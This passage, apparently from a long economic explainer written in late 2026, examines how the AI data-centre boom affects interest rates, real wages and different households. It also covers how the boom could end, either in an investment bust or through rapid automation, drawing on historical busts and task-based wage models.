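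If data-centre spending hardly responds to higher interest rates, the Fed has to reduce other spending by more. Furman estimated that the AI boom had raised US output by 0.6 per cent. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment is 16.1 per cent of GDP, so it would have to fall by almost 4 per cent to offset the boom on its own. In practice, some of the reduction would come from household spending.

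In August Warsh named housing and farming as sectors under strain, though he thought overall financial conditions were not restrictive. Weak housing investment is also making room for data centres. The Minneapolis Fed warned that if rates fell and housing recovered while the AI boom continued, total investment would surge and push rates back up.

### What borrowing by AI firms changes

AI firms can also raise interest rates by selling large amounts of bonds, because they compete with the government and other borrowers for the same savings. Yields on two- to ten-year government bonds had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. Market commentators cited heavy borrowing for AI as one of several reasons, along with geopolitical tensions and the Treasury's bond purchases.

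Government bond yields matter to households because US mortgage rates tend to follow them. If mortgage rates also rose by 0.35 points, the buyer in the table would pay about $90 more a month, before the Fed changed anything. Nobody has shown how much of the rise in yields was due to AI.

Borrowing could make the AI firms themselves more sensitive to rates. A company that builds with bonds instead of its own profits needs investors to keep buying those bonds. According to the minutes, the largest AI builders already had to pay well above government yields because they were issuing so much debt. Even so, an extra percentage point on $100 billion of debt costs only $1 billion a year, while the four largest firms plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. A higher rate would therefore slow the boom less than investors refusing to lend.

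In an October statement published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh said that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since the September rise, and that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning".

### How much real wages have fallen

With hourly pay up 3.0 per cent in the year to November and inflation at 3.7 per cent, the change in real pay is

1.030 ÷ 1.037 − 1 = −0.7%

For someone who works 40 hours a week all year, a loss of 26 cents an hour adds up to about $540.

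The size of the real wage loss depends on the measures used. With PCE inflation of 3.8 per cent, the loss is 0.8 per cent. The employment cost index, which includes benefits and is less affected by changes in the mix of jobs, rose 3.3 per cent in the year to June, which is 0.4 per cent less than July's inflation of 3.7 per cent. Pringle (2026) wrote in *Unless you're helping build a data center or have a side hustle* that incomes were lagging inflation by nearly 2 per cent, but the official pay figures do not support so large a gap.

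Real pay would probably have fallen slightly even without the 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points that the AI buildout adds to inflation.

### Why this is not a wage-price spiral

In a wage-price spiral, workers win large raises, firms charge more to cover them, and workers then ask for more because prices have risen. Firms care about the labour cost of each unit they produce, which rises by roughly pay growth minus productivity growth. If pay rises by 5 per cent and each worker produces 1 per cent more, labour costs per unit rise by about 4 per cent, which is enough to explain high inflation.

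Pay growth in 2026 is too slow to add much to labour costs per unit of output. Productivity has grown by 2.85 per cent a year since 2023, and at that rate pay growth of 3.0 per cent raises unit labour costs by less than 0.2 per cent a year. If productivity grew at its ten-year average of 2.15 per cent, the increase would still be below 1 per cent. Most Fed officials accordingly judged in October that pay growth was broadly consistent with 2 per cent inflation.

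The money from higher prices is therefore going to something other than wages. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. Over a year, pay rises by 3.0 per cent, productivity by 2 per cent and the firm's prices by 3.7 per cent. To sell the same quantity, the firm now spends $60.59 on wages and takes in $103.70. The amount left for energy, materials, tariffs and profit grows from $40 to $43.11, and the workers' share of sales falls from 60 to 58.4 per cent.

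Warsh reported in August that profits at S&P 500 companies had grown by more than 20 per cent in a year, with margins high by historical standards. Some of the other money went to foreign chip makers, some to energy producers and some, through tariffs, to the government.

Slow pay growth makes it hard for the Fed to blame workers for current inflation, and gives it less reason to seek higher unemployment to slow pay. But it doesn't guarantee that inflation will fall. Warsh, citing research from the Chicago and San Francisco Feds, said that pay had long been a poor guide to future inflation.

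### How living standards can fall at full employment

The unemployment rate measures how many people who want work lack it, but not what workers' pay can buy. If prices rise faster than pay, people can keep their jobs and still become poorer.

Living standards depend on both employment and real pay. The employment rate fell from 59.6 to 59.3 per cent in the year to November, and real hourly pay fell by 0.7 per cent. If working hours stayed the same, the average adult therefore earned about 1.2 per cent less from work after inflation. Retirement and the January population update explain some of the fall in the employment rate, and longer working hours may have made up part of the loss.

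Yet household spending rose by more than 2 per cent after inflation in the year to the second quarter, according to Warsh. Paul Donovan of the bank UBS thinks consumers have kept spending by saving less and taking side jobs, as Pringle reported. The wealth effect also raises spending by richer households. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how people who live on wages are doing.

### Who gains and who loses

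The effects differ widely between households. The table compares four invented ones. Each spends all its pay and faces inflation of 3.7 per cent.

| Household | Raise | Higher cost of living | Other effects | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop worker on $40,000, raise of 3% | $1,200 | −$1,480 | None | −$280 |
| Data-centre electrician on $90,000, raise of 8% | $7,200 | −$3,330 | None | +$3,870 |
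| Manager on $120,000, raise of 3%, buying a first home | $3,600 | −$4,440 | −$3,160 from a mortgage rate one point higher | −$4,000 |
| Manager on $120,000, raise of 3%, with $300,000 of shares that rise by 10% | $3,600 | −$4,440 | +$18,900 in share wealth after inflation | +$18,060 |

The two managers have the same job and the same raise, but one is $22,000 better off. A fall in share prices could wipe out the share gain before the manager sells.

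Electricians and machinists near the new data centres have probably gained in real terms because of the "sizable wage premiums" that many Fed officials noted in October, while most other workers have lost a little. A recent graduate who cannot find a first office job loses much more but does not appear in the pay figures. Housebuilders lose work when mortgages become expensive.

**By income.** Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on fuel and electricity. Suppose energy prices rise by 12 per cent and everything else by 3.3 per cent. A family that spends 5 per cent of its budget on energy faces inflation of 3.7 per cent, but one that spends 10 per cent faces 4.2 per cent. If the second family gets a 3 per cent raise, its real pay still falls by 1.1 per cent, and it may have no savings to cover the difference.

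The richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares, so they receive most of the stock market gains from the AI boom. People with savings accounts benefit from higher interest rates. Homeowners who fixed their mortgage rate years ago are protected because their payment stays the same while prices rise. First-time buyers don't have these advantages.

Warsh argued at Jackson Hole that people without financial assets suffer most when the Fed misjudges the economy, because they face high inflation or insecure jobs. But raising rates does not fully protect them. In the model by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, hours worked rise by 1.4 per cent at the start of the technology boom under the Fed's usual policy, but by only 0.6 per cent if the Fed fights inflation aggressively. An hourly worker could lose more from the smaller rise in hours than they gain from inflation that is 0.2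 percentage points lower. The case for raising rates is stronger if waiting would let high inflation become permanent, as Waller fears, because the Fed might then need much larger increases later.

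## How the combination could end

Low unemployment and rising costs could give way to high unemployment in two ways. Investors could stop funding data centres, and the people who build and supply them would lose their jobs. Or AI could improve so quickly that firms replace large numbers of staff with it. Lower interest rates can revive spending after an investment bust, but they would give firms little reason to rehire workers whom AI had replaced.

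### How a levelling-off becomes a slump

Since growth depends on the change in investment, the boom doesn't have to collapse to slow the economy. With spending on data centres and related equipment at about $840 billion a year, and imports taking three quarters of it, a change over the next year would have these direct effects:

| Yearly spending | Change in spending on US production | Effect on GDP growth |
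|---|---|---|
| Rises by $400 billion | +$100 billion | +0.3 points |
| Stays at $840 billion | none | none |
| Falls by half | −$105 billion | −0.3 points |

If the boom has been adding 0.3 percentage points to economic growth, that contribution disappears as soon as spending levels off, even if no builder has lost a job.

Spending may not stay level for long, because orders for equipment depend on how fast customers' demand for computing is growing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 servers that last five years, so it replaces 200 a year. While demand grows by 50 per cent a year, it buys another 500, or 700 in total. If demand stops growing, it needs only the 200 replacements, so its orders fall by 71 per cent although demand has not fallen.

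A bust would also reduce household spending by lowering share prices. If the $40 trillion of shares that American households own lost 20 per cent of their value, and households spent two cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $160 billion, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. If data-centre spending also halved, output would be about 0.8 per cent lower in total. Furman's estimates imply that unemployment rises by about half as much as output falls, so the unemployment rate would go from 4.0 to about 4.4 per cent.

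That calculation leaves out the effects of a jump in uncertainty and higher borrowing costs for companies. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, included both in a simulation of a 20 per cent fall in US shares and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. World output would be 1.3 per cent lower in the first year and US growth would almost stop, according to 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026), a Chinese business news report. If US growth would otherwise have been 2 per cent, unemployment would be about 5 per cent by the same rule of thumb.

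The IMF's worst scenario is similar in size. If AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence, world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The IMF gave no probability for this scenario.

### Railways and telecoms

Two earlier investment booms ended in busts:

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, around 2001 |
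|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Railway shares fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850 | The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 |
| Investment | Peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income | Telecoms firms' capital spending fell by about half between 2000 and 2003 |
| Jobs | Men building railways fell from about 257,000 in 1847 to 59,000 in 1850 | National unemployment rose from 3.9% in December 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003 |
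| Interest rates | The Bank of England raised its rate to 8% in October 1847 | The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001 |

British railway construction kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. Investors had bought their shares in instalments and still owed the companies money, so the companies could keep building. By the time the companies stopped, a poor harvest had made food expensive and Britain was losing gold to pay for imported grain. The Bank of England therefore raised its interest rate during the slump.

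The telecoms bust came at an easier time for the central bank. Companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and many had borrowed to do it. When they cut back, consumer price inflation fell from 3.4 per cent in 2000 to 1.6 per cent in 2002, so the Fed could lower rates. Unemployment still rose by 2.4 percentage points, partly because other technology spending collapsed at the same time and the attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt travel and confidence.

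An AI bust of the same kind would probably leave unemployment between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent, well below the forecasts of 10 to 20 per cent. Fewer American builders would lose work than the railway precedent suggests, because much of the money goes on foreign chips. Asian exporters would suffer more. South Korea's exports, for example, were over 80 per cent higher in September than a year earlier, and that growth depends heavily on AI.

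### Signs of a bust in late 2026

The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). A month later it was slightly lower still. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8 per cent on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

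OpenAI's revenue is the more worrying part of that report. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's target. Two flat months are weak evidence, but this kind of pause would leave the company in the server example with too many servers. Other bad news had less to do with demand. Shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 7.8 per cent after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

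AI firms have borrowed more as their spending has outgrown their profits. They raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS. They also owed $200 billion in private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. That was 8 per cent of all such lending, up from less than 2 per cent in 2016.

Debt makes a bust worse because the equipment securing it loses value quickly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year, 第一财经 reported. Suppose a company borrows $80 million, repayable in five years, against $100 million of chips. A year later, new chips with the same power cost about $67 million. If the company fails, the lender can't recover the full loan by selling the old chips. Lenders who expect this may refuse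 to refinance even companies that are still making their payments.

Optimists reply that the biggest builders can survive a downturn. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said the largest cloud companies had entered the boom with plenty of cash. This is a good argument about Google and Microsoft, but a much weaker one about smaller companies that build data centres on credit, such as CoreWeave, whose bonds fell in October.

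On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, an eighth of the power of a typical AI campus, and five banned all data centres. Lichtenberg cited another count, by Redbud Consulting, of 44 places that passed restrictions.

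These votes will not stop the boom on their own. The communities are small, developers can build elsewhere, and projects already under way can mostly continue. State governments matter more. The governors-elect of Texas and Georgia have both talked about pausing new projects, and in an October poll 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. If several large states paused construction, spending could fall even while demand for AI kept growing. Existing data centres would then gain value, rather than lose it as they would in an ordinary bust.

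So far share prices have fallen while the largest firms' investment has kept growing. That is little reassurance, because construction can continue for a year or two after investors lose confidence, as it did in the railway boom.

The OECD named a crash in AI shares, weak adoption of AI at work and rising energy prices as threats to growth in 2027 and 2028, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026). In its downside scenario, expensive energy and a further fall in share prices reduce world growth in 2027 by about 0.7 percentage points. The OECD's main forecast is still growth of 3.3 per cent.

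### What happens to pay if AI can do nearly everything

The combination could end if AI succeeds and automation speeds up. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how pay changes as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. Their version of the task model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines take over those that need the least first. Production needs every task, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

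People earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of work the economy's machines can do, L is the amount its people can do, and Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines are able to perform. If machines can do ten times as much work as people, the condition holds until Φ reaches 10/11, or 91 per cent. Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them have to do work that a machine could do, and an employer won't pay them more than the machine costs.

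Pay starts to fall before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent.

Building more machines helps workers, because each remaining human task then supports more output. Pay depends on a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain for people, the formulas in the paper, with the values from its simulations, give these results:

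| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what machines earn |

The table's growth rates are far higher than any country has achieved, so only its pattern is useful. Faster automation raises pay until investment can no longer keep up, then lowers it. An investment bust could therefore harm workers by cutting construction jobs immediately and leaving them fewer machines to work with later.

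If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated this happening over 20 years and over five, based on an estimate Hinton made in May 2023. On the five-year path, wages collapse after about three years. Wages also collapse in their simulation of a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, but they start growing again after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

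The model's result changes if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals. Wages then eventually fall even when automation is slow. But if people insist on human judges, priests or carers, enough work can remain for wages to keep rising.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached the more hopeful-sounding conclusion that total wages never fall below what they would be in an economy without AI. In his model, AI can do any job with enough computing power, but computing power always has other uses. If replacing an accountant would tie up $50,000 of computing a year, the accountant can still earn up to $50,000. However, almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers. If output rises from $30 trillion to $300 trillion and wages from $18 trillion to $20 trillion, the labour share drops from 60 to 7 per cent.

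The two models conflict less than they appear to. After the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, people earn what they would have earned if machines had never been able to do any tasks. Restrepo's guarantee is also relative to wages in an economy without AI or computing power. Neither result means that workers will keep their gains above these baselines. Restrepo's guarantee weakens if AI competes with people for other scarce things, such as land or energy.

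Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, also explains why the change could be gradual or sudden. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job only when they have chips to spare, and wages change gradually. If chips are plentiful and firms lack only the know-how, a single breakthrough can automate a job everywhere at once, and pay for that skill drops suddenly. The shortage of memory chips in 2026 suggests that scarce computing power is slowing automation for now, but the data centres under construction will make it less scarce.

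As in the basic task model, pay falls until everyone who wants a job has one, so unemployment appears only when pay can't fall that far. If AI does a task for the equivalent of $10 an hour and the minimum wage is $15, no employer will hire a person for it. Some people may also refuse a job at a third of their old salary, live on savings and drop out of the unemployment figures.

### When AI could replace top experts

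Predicted dates for advanced AI have moved much closer during 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Its authors all expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. In the same month, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. The earliest date in Hinton's 2023 estimate is 2028.

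These forecasts are worth taking seriously because AI has exceeded many of the past year's predictions. But they are about what AI will be able to do, and employers take longer to put new abilities to use. Most US businesses still do not use AI. To replace millions of experts, companies would also need enough chips to run millions of AI systems all day.

Aldasoro and colleagues reported that nearly 80 per cent of firms said in recent calls with investors that they planned to automate more of their work and rely less on labour. Executives have a reason to tell investors this, so it is better evidence of ambition than of future layoffs. If AI that can replace experts arrives in 2027 or 2028, it could have a large effect on employment before 2028, but firms would have to adopt it much faster than they adopted AI in 2026.

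### Whether layoffs could feed on themselves

In Citrini's scenario, layoffs cut spending, which causes more layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might start such a process even if they could all foresee the result.

Suppose ten competing firms can each replace one worker with AI and save $30,000 a year after paying for it. Each laid-off worker then spends $40,000 less on the industry's products. A firm that acts alone loses only a tenth of that, $4,000, so it gains $26,000. But if all ten do it, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000 in sales, which leaves it $10,000 worse off. Even then, no firm can gain by keeping its worker. A monopoly would keep its workers, because it would bear the whole loss in sales itself.

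This happens only if the lost spending is larger than the saving. With the paper's illustrative values, the lost spending is half the saving, so firms still profit from automation, although they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. The model also has no central bank and covers one industry in one period, so it cannot show whether layoffs keep spreading.

A simple calculation can test that. For each layoff, the number of further layoffs is roughly

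x = (1 − r) × m × d × k

Here r is the share of lost pay that benefits or a new job replace, m is the share of the remaining loss that the worker cuts from spending, d is the share of that spending that went to US producers, and k is how much firms cut their wage bills for each dollar of lost sales. The rounds shrink and the process dies out if x is below 1, but they keep growing if x is above 1.

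Suppose workers cut their spending by 90 cents for each dollar of income they lose, and 85 per cent of that spending went to US producers:

| Lost pay replaced | Wage cut per dollar of lost sales | Further layoffs per 100 | Total layoffs per 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.60 | 18 | 122 |
| 30% | $0.60 | 32 | 147 |
| None | $0.60 | 46 | 185 |
| None | $1.00 | 77 | 426 |
| None | $1.50 | 115 | No limit |

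Firms spend about 60 cents of each dollar of sales on labour, so cutting wage bills in line with sales gives the first three rows. Layoffs then make a slump about a fifth to four fifths deeper, but they eventually stop. The loop runs unchecked, as in Citrini's memo, only if firms cut their wage bills by far more than they lose in sales. In the memo, this happens because companies threatened by AI use it to cut staff even faster. But cuts that large would normally raise profits, so the result depends on what owners do with the money.

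**Owners' spending.** If a firm replaces a worker earning $80,000 with AI costing $24,000, its profit rises by $56,000. If benefits or a new job replace 30 per cent of the lost pay, the worker spends about $43,000 less on US products. If investors value the firm at 20 times its profit, its shares gain $1.1 million. Owners who spend two cents of each dollar gained would then spend about $22,000 more, offsetting about half of the worker's cut. Investment and taxes could make up for the rest. The loop can run only if owners save nearly all of their gains, or if share prices fall and leave them no gains to spend. Layoffs would therefore be most dangerous during an investment bust.

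**Public transfers.** Unemployment benefits do little to slow the loop when well-paid staff lose their jobs. A payment of $500 a week, close to the maximum in many states, replaces about a third of an $80,000 salary, and in most states it lasts at most 26 weeks. Larger or longer payments would slow the loop more, as the table shows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation over a basic income, which they point out would not stop any firm from automating, but transfers can still support spending.

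**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve could cut its rate by almost four percentage points before reaching zero. If each point raises spending by 0.5 per cent of GDP, an assumption that may be too high or too low, the cuts would add about 2 per cent, or $670 billion a year. That would replace the spending lost when about 10 million people earning $80,000 lose their jobs, including the further layoffs. Job losses and falling spending could still reinforce each other if layoffs were larger than that, came faster than lower rates could work, or happened while energy prices and tariffs kept inflation too high for the Fed to cut.

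All three brakes would have to be weak at once for the loop to keep going. Investors did not expect this in early December. In Citrini's memo, the yield on ten-year government bonds starts falling from 4.3 per cent in late 2026 as investors foresee a collapse in spending. The actual yield on 4 December was 5.02 per cent, and investors expected the Fed to keep raising rates.

### How to tell the two apart

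The unemployment rate alone could not show which of the two had happened. Other figures could:

| | Investment bust | Faster automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Falls sharply | Stays high or keeps growing |
| Profits | Fall first at chip makers, AI companies and data-centre builders | Rise at first, both at AI suppliers and at firms that replace staff |
| Unemployment | Rises first in construction and at suppliers, then more widely, and falls as spending recovers | Rises first among office workers, including experienced ones, and stays high after spending recovers |
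| Inflation | Slows, with chips and electronics leading | Slows for office services, while chips and electricity stay expensive |
| Output per hour | Grows slowly or unevenly | Grows much faster |

AI investment is the best single guide to whether rising unemployment comes from a bust or from AI replacing workers. Firms that are successfully replacing staff need more computing, so a fall in data-centre spending alongside rising unemployment would point to a bust. Bans on construction could also reduce spending, but they would raise the price of renting computing power, whereas a bust would lower it.

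Profits are harder to interpret. They rise at first if automation works, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect them to fall alongside mass layoffs if firms have destroyed their own customers' incomes. Profits would also fall in a bust, but different companies would suffer. In Citrini's scenario, AI suppliers still report record sales while shops and banks lose customers.

Overall inflation could be a misleading measure in either case, because a war or a new tariff can raise it regardless of AI's effects. Prices of memory chips and of legal or accounting services would be better indicators.

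Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of whether AI caused them. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. That may be true, but a company that has overhired or lost sales would rather credit AI than admit a mistake. In a bust, many firms would probably give the same explanation for layoffs.

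An AI bust could also lead firms to automate office jobs. The telecoms bust left behind cheap fibre-optic cable that later carried streaming video, and an AI bust would leave data centres that new owners could buy at a discount. AI would become cheaper just as firms were looking for ways to cut costs. The effect would be shorter than it was with cable, because the chips would be useful for only a few years. Unemployment would rise first among builders and suppliers, and office jobs would not return when the rest of the economy recovered.
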